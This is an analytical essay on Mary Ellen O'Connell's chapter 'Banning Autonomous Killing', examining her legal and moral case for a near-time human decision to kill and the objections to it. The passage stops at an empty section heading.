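# Mary Ellen O'Connell's "Banning Autonomous Killing" and its argument for human decision

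## The chapter, its author and the weapons it discusses

Mary Ellen O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) is a book chapter on the law and ethics of weapons that choose their own targets. O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a human being must make the ultimate decision to kill at or very near the time of the lethal impact, which she calls a "near-time" decision. She also argues that states should negotiate a treaty banning fully autonomous killing. Every weapon involves earlier human decisions, such as those to design, program and deploy it, so her rule concerns how long before the death the last human decision may come.

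O'Connell joined Notre Dame in 2005 and works mainly on the law governing the use of force. According to Notre Dame Law School's *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, she chaired the International Law Association's Committee on the Use of Force from 2005 to 2010 and was then a vice president of the American Society of International Law. She also worked for three years in the 1990s as a military educator for the US Department of Defense in Germany, according to the Kroc Institute's *Mary Ellen O'Connell*.

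O'Connell came to autonomous weapons through her work on drones. In *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (2010), a study of US strikes in Pakistan, she argued that the strikes appeared to violate fundamental law. She also noted that drone pilots tended to trust the computer's reading of a target over their own. Later that year, in *The International Law of Drones*, she predicted drones whose computers would launch attacks based on pre-set parameters, with no person making the decision in real time.

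O'Connell thought existing law quite adequate for drones and objected to where the United States used them, but she wants a new rule for autonomous weapons. In February 2013 she told Ó Súilleabháin, in *Interview With Mary Ellen O'Connell, International Law Expert, on US Drone Policy* (2013), that a drone was preferable to a high-flying bomber in Afghanistan, where an armed conflict was under way. She wrote in her abstract that drones already put the human conscience at an extreme distance from the target in space, and that a fully autonomous system can distance it in time as well, since someone may program the computer years before the killing.

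O'Connell's chapter is the last of twelve in *The American Way of Bombing*, a volume that Matthew Evangelista and Henry Shue edited for Cornell University Press. The chapter is in a part on constructing new norms. The book follows the norms of aerial bombardment from Italian and British colonial attacks on rebellious villagers to recent efforts to avoid civilian deaths. It also contains Dill's *The American way of bombing and international law* (2014).

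### The debate between 2010 and 2013

O'Connell began her research in 2010 and describes the law as it stood in mid-2013. The debate moved quickly between those dates. On November 19, 2012, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report urging states to prohibit weapons with full autonomy to decide when to apply lethal force. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

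On April 9, 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, issued a report calling for a moratorium on what he termed lethal autonomous robotics. (A special rapporteur is an independent expert who investigates a subject for the UN Human Rights Council.) As O'Connell describes the moratorium, states would not go beyond the design stage until a panel of experts had worked out an international policy. When Heyns presented the report on May 30, he warned of "mechanical slaughter". Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records that session as the first time states had discussed the issue in an international forum. Human Rights Watch (2013) had endorsed the report earlier that month, writing that decisions to use lethal force against a person "must always be made by a human being".

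O'Connell took the Human Rights Watch report and the Pentagon directive as signs of a developing norm against fully autonomous decisions to kill. This seems generous to the directive. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not specify how close to the attack that judgment had to come, and it did not ban any class of weapon outright. A system outside the pre-approved categories needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive most of the conditions in cases of urgent military need.

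### What counts as an autonomous weapon

When O'Connell started work, scientists had no agreed definition of a fully autonomous weapon. She reports that a common definition had emerged by mid-2013, and quotes the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further involvement from its operator. "Engage" is military language for attack. The definition also includes systems that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can select and attack a target without further input from that person.

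Heyns used nearly the same definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon kept the 2012 wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023. O'Connell usually writes "fully autonomous" weapons, while UN documents use "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, however far away its pilot is. The pilots O'Connell described in 2010 worked from trailers in Nevada, watching video from the aircraft, and a former CIA lawyer told her that decisions to fire in Pakistan were made at the agency's headquarters in Virginia. A human being still chose the target and ordered the strike. Heyns made the same distinction. CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots* quotes him as saying that drones still have a "human in the loop", whereas the robots he was worried about have on-board computers that decide whom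 to target. In practice the distinction can be less clear. O'Connell remarked that pilots deferred to the computer, and concluded that autonomy in deciding to strike, though not technically present, was "becoming the reality".

Land mines are the opposite case, because nobody decides anything at the moment a mine goes off, and the person who laid it may be long gone. O'Connell observes that if every weapon triggered by its target counted as autonomous, camouflaged pits and spring guns would qualify, and the category would be as old as weaponry. A mine does not select its target, since it detonates under whatever meets its trigger conditions. The Pentagon left mines out of its directive, but O'Connell still considers them because a rule about the timing of human decisions would affect them too.

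Defensive systems such as Phalanx are harder to classify. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects US Navy ships, chiefly against incoming missiles, which it can search for, track and fire on by itself. O'Connell quotes a description of Phalanx, Patriot missile batteries and torpedo-firing sea mines as systems in which a human remains in charge but "not in a directly supervisory manner". She classes them all as existing semi-autonomous or passive autonomous weapons, and reports the general view in 2013 that no state yet had a fully autonomous one. Under a literal reading of the directive, though, Phalanx appears to be a supervised autonomous weapon.

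The Pentagon allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so long as the weapons did not select human beings as targets. For this purpose, the department cared less about whether a machine chose the target than about what the target was and whether the use was defensive.

Estimates O'Connell collected of when more capable weapons would arrive ranged from 2015 to 2050. In 2011, a military ethicist cautioned that engineers disagreed about whether a truly autonomous robot was possible. Weeks later, a former US Air Force research scientist called the technology a "slam-dunk" and attributed the delay to "cultural resistance".

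### The law on killing

International law has no legislature, so states make most of it through treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it. A practice becomes binding as customary international law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to. Lawyers also recognise general principles of law and a small class of peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) that no treaty may override. O'Connell connects peremptory norms with natural law, the theory that some legal norms rest on moral principles that states cannot change by agreement or practice.

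O'Connell returned to the subject in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), where she counted at least four bodies of law that apply to these weapons: the law on resort to force, international humanitarian law, human rights law and arms control law.

The law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, determines whether a state may use military force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits force, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise it, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". O'Connell reads the self-defence exception narrowly, relying on decisions of the International Court of Justice. On her reading, the attack must be significant, and the defending state may strike only on the territory of a state legally responsible for it. She adds that states appear to tolerate outside help to a government fighting an insurgency. Self-defence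 must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if it is a last resort and can achieve its defensive purpose, and proportionate if the loss of life and destruction are not excessive for the objective.

International humanitarian law (IHL, or *jus in bello*) applies once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. Its main texts are the Hague Conventions, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross also published a large study of the customary rules. Soldiers may kill enemy fighters without warning but may not target civilians. Some unintended civilian deaths can be lawful if they are not disproportionate to the military gain. Because these rules apply only in armed conflict, whether a killing is lawful can depend on what counts as one. The committee that O'Connell chaired examined hundreds of violent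 situations since 1945 and settled on two minimum criteria, which she sets out in her 2010 article on drones: organised armed groups, and fighting of some intensity between them. A government's declaration that it is at war does not meet these criteria.

Everywhere else, human rights law governs, and it applies the standard for police, who may kill only when immediately necessary to save a life. The United Nations' 1990 principles for law enforcement allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The standard does not allow collateral damage. O'Connell told Ó Súilleabháin that police may shoot a dangerous fugitive who resists arrest, but not if bystanders are going to die.

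Two American operations that O'Connell discusses show the difference. In April 2009 US Navy snipers shot three Somali pirates who were holding a ship's captain, after the officer in charge judged that the captain's life was in immediate danger. Although military personnel fired the shots, this was law enforcement, and in O'Connell's account it met the police standard. In November 2002 CIA agents in Djibouti fired missiles from a drone at a car in Yemen, far from any fighting, and killed all six people inside, including a suspected al-Qaeda lieutenant. O'Connell called that strike unlawful in 2004. Asma Jahangir, who then held the UN post that Heyns later held, had already called it "a clear case of extrajudicial killing".

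The United States rejected that finding, answering that the law of armed conflict covered the strike. O'Connell recounts that the Bush and Obama administrations both maintained that they could target al-Qaeda members wherever they found them. Her account of the law is thus strict, and the government whose weapons she was writing about did not share it. She has not softened her position since. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, she calls the US attacks on small boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, which began in September 2025, summary executions.

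Necessity appears in all three of these bodies of law, with a different threshold in each. The threshold is strictest for the police and loosest on the battlefield. O'Connell treats necessity as the most important guide to how much force the law allows, and she holds that the peacetime standard should prevail in close cases.

Arms control law deals with the weapons themselves. The most relevant treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose full title refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". It works through protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. In late 2013 they agreed to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons the following year, and campaigners hoped that it would lead to a Protocol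 VI. O'Connell welcomed the decision as a promising start. By 2023 she was stressing that the CCW concerns how weapons behave on the battlefield and does not address the prior question of whether anyone had the right to use force.

The chapter has three parts. O'Connell begins with the technology and the definitions, and answers some early arguments against making a new rule. In "Lawful and Ethical Killing", she sets out the law described above, traces it to the just war tradition of Augustine and Aquinas, and draws from it the requirement of a human decision. In "Norm Building", she discusses how states might create such a rule and proposes the treaty.

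## Why O'Connell says a human must decide to kill

O'Connell does not number her premises. She says that lawful killing requires conscience and draws her conclusion in the same paragraph. Accountability and the ease of killing come slightly later. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. International law forbids killing except where it is necessary.
2. Judging that a killing is necessary takes an exercise of conscience.
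3. Whoever makes that judgement must be someone whom others can hold accountable for it.
4. A machine has no conscience, and it cannot form the guilty intention (*mens rea*) that criminal law generally requires for a conviction.
5. Therefore a human being must make the decision to kill.

The necessity premise is legal, with moral roots. The conscience premise is moral, though O'Connell states it as a condition of lawful killing. She introduces accountability by describing criminal law, then demands it of anyone who kills. The premise about machines is factual. She also requires that the decision come at or near the time of impact. That requirement does not follow from these premises alone, since a programmer working years earlier also has a conscience.

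### Could a machine ever qualify?

O'Connell argues that machines cannot have a conscience, which she lists with common sense and intuition among the qualities that seem "unprogrammable". She also argues that a human must make the decision to kill even if machines could have a conscience. She tends not to distinguish between these two claims.

O'Connell gives two reasons why a human must decide to kill. In "Lawful and Ethical Killing" she writes that even a computer that replicated the human conscience must not decide, because nobody could hold it accountable. In her conclusion she says that even if programmers overcame the obstacles, people must not give up "sovereignty" over having a conscience and being subject to accountability, because she thinks too much of community and personhood depends on these to risk losing them.

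Engineers could in principle refute O'Connell's claim that machines cannot have a conscience, but not her claim that the decision must stay human. The second claim needs its own defence, and she gives it only a few sentences. It is not obvious that a navy would weaken conscience elsewhere by letting a computer fire.

Neither claim depends on machines being bad at applying the law. Some critics argued that no computer could judge necessity, because the judgement is subjective. O'Connell compares this to the old prediction that no computer could outwit a person at chess. She writes that it now seems "well within the realm of the possible" that computers will do what experienced battlefield lawyers do. This is a large concession, since much of the case against autonomous weapons at the time was that they would misapply the rules.

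### From necessity to conscience

O'Connell traces the necessity premise to Augustine. Drawing on Aristotle and Cicero, he treated peace as the normal state and held that only restoring peace justifies violence. On the battlefield, she applies necessity before the rules on sparing civilians. Her main authority is 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which she reads as allowing attacks on irregular fighters only when necessary.

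Many military lawyers would dispute this. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller states the usual rule that IHL allows soldiers to kill a uniformed enemy "anywhere, anytime, with any amount of force". That includes an enemy asleep far behind the front, but not one who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. On this view, soldiers may shoot members of the enemy's forces without first deciding whether each shot is necessary. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky oppose autonomous weapons, as O'Connell does, but report that key states and commentators largely rejected the 2009 guidance.

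The guidance itself says, in a passage O'Connell quotes, that necessity is unlikely to add much to the specific rules in large battles between organised forces. It says necessity is likely to matter more in occupied territory and in operations that resemble policing. So the premise is strong for police and for a state deciding whether to go to war, but much weaker in open combat between armies.

O'Connell's argument is weakest where it moves from necessity to conscience. She writes that the lawful use of lethal force "requires an exercise of conscience", and supports this with two observations. A president or soldier with the legal right to kill still makes a moral judgement in doing so, and in rare cases conscience may compel someone to defy the law. Both seem true. But in the first case the legal right is settled before conscience is exercised, and in the second conscience opposes the law.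 Neither shows that killing without reflection is unlawful, and a soldier breaks no rule of IHL merely by shooting an enemy fighter without a moment's thought.

O'Connell answers that law and morality are not separate in this way. She says current law reflects what necessity permits "as a moral and ethical matter". This will satisfy readers who accept natural law. But a government lawyer who thinks states make the law by agreement and practice will still see the conscience premise as a moral claim that states have yet to adopt.

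Some writers still defend the moral claim that a human must decide to kill. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, argues that the decision to end a life "requires a conscience", regardless of the machine's accuracy.

Heller objects that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote and decides nothing itself. A rule might be to fire when a camera image matches a stored one with a probability above 95 percent. The people who chose those rules have decided to kill, and they have consciences. He adds that armies have long attacked targets they could not individually specify. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range, and infantry fire into areas where they only suspect an enemy.

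*Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015), an essay based on testimony to a CCW expert meeting, makes a similar point. It argues that few soldiers weigh their enemy's moral worth each time they fire, and that nobody expects a guided missile to show its targets consideration. If killing requires moral reflection, designers and commanders could do the reflecting.

O'Connell could reply that someone who writes a rule without knowing whom it will kill has not exercised conscience about that person's death. That seems reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on when the decision is made and less on whether a human makes it.

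### What if machines obey the rules better?

O'Connell presents the views of people who think machines will kill more lawfully than humans. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School told a reporter that his artificial intelligence would commit "fewer ethical lapses" than a human force. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in US Army-funded work, argued that software could take account of proportionality, surrender and uncertainty. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expected robots to make more accurate life-and-death decisions in medicine as well as in war.

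Heller, who develops this objection furthest, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Research in psychology describes people as subject to bias, fatigue and stress, and as performing worst when in danger. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion does not help in such cases, because the soldier believes the victim is an enemy.

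Heller's evidence about machines is weaker. In one of his examples, a commercial system sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about as well as people do. That task is very different from distinguishing a fighter from a farmer under fire. Heller acknowledges that autonomous weapons could not match soldiers' compliance when he wrote and may never do so. Still, the technology keeps improving while soldiers' judgement mostly does not, so it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on the hope that he is wrong.

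O'Connell's argument does not rest on that hope, but she needs to explain why a human should decide even if it means more dead civilians. Her 2023 essay responds to the US government's claim that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. O'Connell argues that if a weapon is used in an attack that violates the UN Charter, it does not matter how carefully it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. This is correct as law, but it is equally true of an aggressor's rifles, and it does not address the case of a state that is lawfully defending itself.

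Shany and Shereshevsky come closer to an answer. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can comply with IHL better than people can, but still oppose using them without human control. They point out that IHL permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never obliges them to. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of an enemy who ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. An autonomous weapon that attacks everything matching its target description removes the possibility of holding fire, and may use all the force the law permits against every legitimate target.

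They base their case on the capacity to choose, whatever the motive, so even a whim would count. This lets them avoid the familiar reply that soldiers feel rage as well as pity. It also strengthens O'Connell's weakest step, because she then has to show only that the law leaves room for refusal and that replacing soldiers with machines would remove it, not that the law requires conscience in each killing.

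The value of this space is open to question. Heller, who addressed earlier versions of this argument, cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90 percent of soldiers fire at the enemy in combat. He also recalls British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who could have shot a German enjoying the spring weather but frightened him off instead. Their sergeant complained that the man would now report the position of their trenches. Mercy of this kind may endanger the soldier's own comrades.

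Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. They say it would weaken if engineers built weapons that imitated human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. They ask only that a human be formally able to refuse, and a soldier keeps that ability even when deferring to a computer's recommendation. O'Connell worried in 2010 about this kind of deference among drone pilots, so she seems to want more from the human than they do.

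### Who answers for the killing

O'Connell argues that existing systems hold someone accountable for a killing only if they had a certain state of mind, which a computer does not have. She worries that the rules on the use of force will probably come to matter less if nobody answers for violations.

One response is that states could assign responsibility to a commander or some other person instead of putting the machine on trial. Defense One's essay suggests stipulating a responsible party, and admits that this may be unfair to that person. Victims would have someone to claim against, but this would not be the kind of accountability O'Connell describes, because a person can be blamed for an attack without having intended or foreseen anything wrong.

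Heller thinks ordinary criminal law can cover most war crimes involving autonomous weapons. A programmer or operator is guilty if they use such a weapon intending a war crime or knowing that one is virtually certain, and in some cases recklessness is enough. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it may not have known of the fault, but a programmer who did could be liable for aiding the crime.

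The remaining case is an error nobody foresaw, for which nobody is criminally responsible. Heller replies that the same gap in responsibility exists with human soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank lacks the intent for a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The soldier's commander is not liable either, because command responsibility covers failures to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, and the soldier committed none. On this account, the important question is whether machines would make such errors more often than people.

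This is a good answer to anyone who says that autonomous weapons create a wholly new gap. It less clearly defeats O'Connell's argument, because she asks for a decision by someone who "may be held accountable", not for a guarantee of conviction. In the ambulance case, investigators can ask the soldier what he saw, and a court can disbelieve him. If a machine makes an unforeseen error, investigators can examine the logs, but the people they question will not have seen the target.

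But a commander who knowingly launches an autonomous weapon can be held accountable for the launch, and that might satisfy the accountability premise. O'Connell disagrees in her 2023 essay, arguing that international humanitarian law obliges commanders to oversee battlefield operations and that the "broader human involvement" accepted by the United States appears to fall short of this duty. Without the duty to oversee, accountability seems to require a responsible person somewhere in the chain of command, but not necessarily one who chooses each target.

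### Whether robots make killing too easy

O'Connell's remaining argument in the chapter is that it is already "proving too easy to kill with robots", and that letting a program decide would make it easier still. Unlike the rest of her case, this is a prediction about how people and governments will behave. Schwarz and Dorsey, writing after a UN vote in November 2025, express a similar worry when they call for binding rules so that autonomy does not make violence "easier to unleash".

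Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is the related argument that they make it easier for democracies to go to war, because voters tolerate wars more readily when their own soldiers are not dying. He thinks critics understate this effect. Experiments in two Western countries found that public support for military action fell as foreign civilian deaths rose, so a weapon that spared civilians would also make voters more willing to support war.

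He still rejects it as a ground for a ban. High-altitude bombers, drones and sniper rifles all protect the people who use them, so the argument would be a reason to ban those too. A ban would also bind states fighting in self-defence. Ukraine, for instance, would have to endanger soldiers where it could have sent machines, so that other governments might be more reluctant to start wars.

O'Connell might accept part of this, given her record of opposing drone strikes outside armed conflict. Her evidence is a bigger problem. To show how easy killing has become, she cites her own 2011 article on drones, *Seductive Drones*, but a person decides on every drone strike. If killing became too easy while humans were still deciding, requiring a human decision may not make it much harder. The argument supports restraint in using remote weapons generally, but only modestly supports her particular rule.

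### Unpredictability and dignity

By 2023 O'Connell had added two reasons, one of which concerns machine learning. She describes learning programs as a "black box" whose decisions even their creators cannot foresee, so people have to find out how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets by observing whom it kills. A weapon programmed to target members of ISIS might learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, whom the authorities there also call terrorists, watch and detain. Such a weapon could kill indiscriminately, which is a ground for banning it under the CCW. It could also start a war by attacking where no one had the right to use force.

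This is a serious objection to a weapon that keeps learning after launch, but a weaker one to a weapon whose developers test and lock the software beforehand. The locked weapon may still misidentify people, but it will not learn a new category of enemy. The objection also fits awkwardly with O'Connell's earlier concession, because a computer that could reliably do a battlefield lawyer's work would be predictable in the respect that matters most. She does not ultimately rely on this objection, writing that even if scientists solve the black box problem, the missing human conscience remains an "insurmountable barrier".

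Her other new reason is human dignity. She observes that robots now slaughter cattle in the United States without a human conscience involved in each death, and fears that people could die the same way. She thinks respect for dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to take a human life. A machine, in her view, might imitate compassion but could not feel it. She even says that any decision by a human being, however impaired, respects the victim more than mechanised killing does. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that algorithms reduce their targets to data points.

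Heller replies that people on the ground are just as faceless to the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet, and that someone under fire from a distance cannot tell whether a human or a machine launched the missile. O'Connell presumably means that a person need only be present at the decision, not at the scene, since otherwise she would have to condemn the bomber crew too. Even so, her comparison is hard to accept without exceptions, because it implies that a soldier who kills out of racial hatred shows the victim more respect than a machine with no motive.

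There is precedent for putting dignity ahead of the number of lives saved. Defense One's essay recalls that in 2006 German judges struck down a law allowing the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects whose deaths the state could decide on in advance in order to save others. People can also oppose a ban without believing that autonomous weapons respect dignity. Perišić (2025) finds that opponents of a total ban often just think other solutions are more appropriate.

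Heller calls the belief that machines must not kill people an "article of faith" that people either accept or reject. He may be right that no evidence could settle it, but no evidence could settle the opposing belief either, that a lower death toll outweighs the loss of a human decision.

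## What the proposed ban would cover and whether it needs a treaty

O'Connell proposes a treaty requiring human beings to make any decision for the "near-time application of offensive lethal force" to people or property. The word "offensive" leaves room for defensive systems. Including property broadens the rule to cover, for example, a weapon that hunts for enemy radars, even if nobody is in the radar station. The treaty would be much like an executive order that the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed, declaring deliberate attacks by fully autonomous weapons a violation of the law of war.

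O'Connell leaves the details to negotiators, but says the ban would focus on the type of computer program loaded on a weapon. She admits that a program is less tangible than a land mine, and answers that an earlier generation worked to end nuclear proliferation and chemical and biological weapons. That comparison helps less than she suggests, because inspectors can look for uranium or nerve gas, whereas two identical aircraft might differ only in their software. A ban on a type of program also differs from a rule about timing, because it would not cover simple land mines, which contain no program, and she wants the norm to affect land mines.

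### Whether the programmer has already decided

The main objection to the near-time requirement, which Heller shares, is that people have already decided when they write a weapon's targeting rules. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) make this case in detail in *Out of the Loop*. They accept that machines are unlikely for the foreseeable future to make the subjective judgements the law requires, such as how much harm to civilians is excessive, but they argue that people can make those judgements in advance. A programmer might set a numerical level of doubt about a target's identity above which the weapon holds its fire. The commander then judges whether the settings suit the particular battlefield, ideally with the option of adjusting them, and orders the launch. On this view, humans are never really "out of the loop", so no new rule is needed to keep them in it.

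O'Connell replies that the lapse of time is the critical issue. She thinks most people would agree that no human is meaningfully involved in a killing if the computer was programmed to kill months or years before the operation. The legal principles on killing developed around weapons with a much closer connection between the decision and the death. She says Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the human input could come long before the attack but fail to address what follows from this.

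The accusation is not quite fair, because Schmitt and Thurnher call time a "particularly critical issue". They give the example of a weapon whose settings depend on the observed pattern of life in an area. People's habits change, so the longer the weapon operates after it was last programmed, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it.

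Both sides think delay matters, but for different reasons. Schmitt and Thurnher think it makes mistakes more likely, so a long delay might be acceptable where little changes, such as an empty stretch of ocean. O'Connell's concern is that nobody exercises conscience when the death happens. Better sensors could reduce the risk of mistakes but would not address her concern.

### Five weapons

O'Connell discusses some existing weapons, but her verdict on others has to be inferred from the rule and her later writing. The times below are approximate.

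| Weapon | Time from human decision to impact | Can a human abort? | Verdict | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Usually seconds | Until firing, and sometimes afterwards | Allowed | Inferred |
| Land mine | Days to decades | No, short of clearing the mine | Prohibited | O'Connell's, by implication |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About half an hour | No | Might need refitting so that a human can abort | O'Connell's, tentative |
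| Iron Dome | Seconds if an operator orders the interception, otherwise the time since activation | Yes | Arguably allowed, on home territory or the high seas | O'Connell's, tentative |
| Loitering munition searching for two hours | Up to two hours | Depends on the design | Prohibited if it chooses its own target | Inferred |

The drone is the easy case, at least under this rule. O'Connell's objections to drone strikes outside armed conflict rest on other law.

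O'Connell says a ban on autonomous killing could reinforce the existing prohibition on land mines, and could even lead states outside the land mines treaty to consider themselves bound. This seems optimistic, since a government that has refused an explicit ban on mines would be unlikely to accept an indirect one.

The intercontinental missile is a stranger inclusion, because a human chooses the target and orders the launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. O'Connell includes it because nobody can call it back during the many minutes before impact. If this is a defect, other long-range weapons share it. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile, the AGM-129A, with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At an airliner's speed, that flight would take about four hours, during which a school could reopen or a convoy could drive away.

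Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down incoming rockets, can operate automatically, but a human monitors it and can intervene. O'Connell would arguably allow such defensive weapons "greater automaticity", provided they operate on the state's own territory or on the high seas. Read literally, this condition would exclude an air defence battery that a state stations in an allied country at that country's request, although such a battery is no more offensive than Iron Dome.

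The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons would need much more work. IHL does not use it to define an attack, which under Additional Protocol I is violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". O'Connell appears to call a weapon defensive if it intercepts something already on its way, whether or not the state using it is fighting in self-defence. Air combat would be hard to classify this way. She quotes a Pentagon official who said in 2007 that remote control was too limited for air-to-air fighting, offensive or defensive, which required a fully autonomous system.

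In 2012, the Pentagon's exception for supervised defensive weapons covered only the defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles. In 2023, the Pentagon extended it to the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, and then usually crashes into it. One that an operator steers onto a target is much like a piloted drone. But if a commander gives it only a search area and a type of target and leaves the rest to the weapon, it seems to be what O'Connell wants to ban. In her 2023 essay, she identifies the step beyond drones as the ability to select targets "unknown at the time the weapon is deployed". The Pentagon's directive does not rule out a two-hour search as such, but it requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions,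 and otherwise to stop or request further instructions.

The ability to abort might satisfy O'Connell in the case of the intercontinental missile, so perhaps it would also satisfy her if an operator watched the loitering munition and could call it off. But that operator would be vetoing a target the machine had chosen, while the officer who launched the missile chose the target personally. This difference seems at least as important as the delay. Any time limit short enough to prohibit a two-hour search would also prohibit a four-hour cruise missile flight to a particular building, unless someone could abort the flight. A rule requiring a human to choose the specific target would separate the two cases better than a time limit would.

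### How near is near-time?

O'Connell says the interval between the use of force and the lethal impact should be "close", but she sets no time limit. She adds that the nature of the target might indicate how much time to require: "more for a single enemy combatant, less for a squadron of attack drones".

This remark probably means that a person should have longer to deliberate before killing someone than before shooting down drones that are attacking quickly and have nobody on board. The word "required" fits this reading better. The remark could also refer to the interval she has just mentioned, but then she would allow a longer gap between decision and death for a human target than for a group of machines, which is the opposite of what her concern with conscience would suggest.

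O'Connell's 2023 essay also supports the second reading. In it she endorses four conditions for "meaningful human control" that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed. The human must be fully aware of the situation in a specific attack, be able to perceive unexpected changes, keep the power to suspend or abort the attack, and have time to deliberate on its significance. These conditions are more useful to a treaty drafter than "near-time" because they describe what the person must be able to do. They are also stricter. An Iron Dome operator with seconds to react would probably not meet the last condition, and the essay does not repeat the exception for defensive weapons.

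### Banning a weapon before it exists

Richard Jackson, a civilian lawyer at the Pentagon, had argued that states cannot develop a treaty on a technology that is not yet in use. O'Connell counters that states banned blinding laser weapons before they came into use, and banned all forms of human cloning when nobody could clone a human being.

The cloning example is weak. O'Connell identifies it in her own note as a March 2005 declaration in which the UN General Assembly called on member states to prohibit cloning. It is not a treaty, and General Assembly declarations do not normally bind states.

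The CCW's Protocol IV, a binding ban on blinding lasers, is a real precedent and refutes Jackson's claim that such a treaty is impossible. Schmitt and Thurnher accept it as the only contemporary example but think it proves little, because states gave up very little. A laser that dazzles temporarily can generally serve the same military purpose as a blinding one. Autonomous weapons offer more, since according to Schmitt and Thurnher they keep working when an enemy jams the link to the operator, react faster than people can, and need fewer personnel. The laser ban also depends on a physical effect, permanent blindness, which is easier to define than the degree of human involvement in a decision.

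O'Connell has practical reasons for acting early. She thinks states may find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet have, and that restrictions tend to be harder to obtain once a technology is in use. She also suggests building the rule step by step from the principles that govern existing near-autonomous systems, so that negotiators would not have to regulate something purely hypothetical. This is a reasonable case for starting talks early, but it gives less reason to expect the major military powers to agree to anything.

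### Florini's three conditions

To judge the ban's prospects, O'Connell uses a 1996 article by Ann Florini on how international norms evolve. According to Florini, a new norm needs three conditions at the same time. It must be prominent, either because someone actively promotes it or because it arose in a conspicuous state. It must also fit with existing norms, and the environment must favour it.

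O'Connell thought the norm was quickly gaining prominence. The public debate was at first about drones, which she recognised was not quite the same subject, but by 2013 campaigners, the UN special rapporteur and the CCW's parties had taken up autonomous weapons. She suggested that a charismatic figure might make a ban unstoppable, as Princess Diana had helped the campaign against land mines. But Diana could draw attention to people whom mines had already maimed, and a campaign to ban a weapon in advance has no such victims.

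It was also unclear whether the public agreed with O'Connell. She cites a 2012 poll in which 76 percent of likely American voters approved of using drones to kill terrorists, but says support later fell.

O'Connell thought the ban met the coherence requirement in Florini's test because it followed naturally from arms control law and the law on killing. That requirement is lenient, since both logical extensions of existing law and necessary changes to it qualify. Schmitt and Thurnher would deny that any change is necessary. They argue that the law already forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting the operator at significant risk.

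O'Connell thought the environment was the unmet condition. In mid-2013 states were acquiring drones and developing robots, most showed little interest in new regulation, and manufacturers hoped to win contracts while defence budgets were tight. In the United States the environment now looks worse for her proposal. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with initial operations by October 1, 2027. The command's mission is to rapidly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many unmanned weapons still have a human operator, so the plan does not formally conflict with O'Connell's rule. But a military that has built careers and a command around autonomous warfare will have more to lose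 from a ban.

### From a new norm to an existing prohibition

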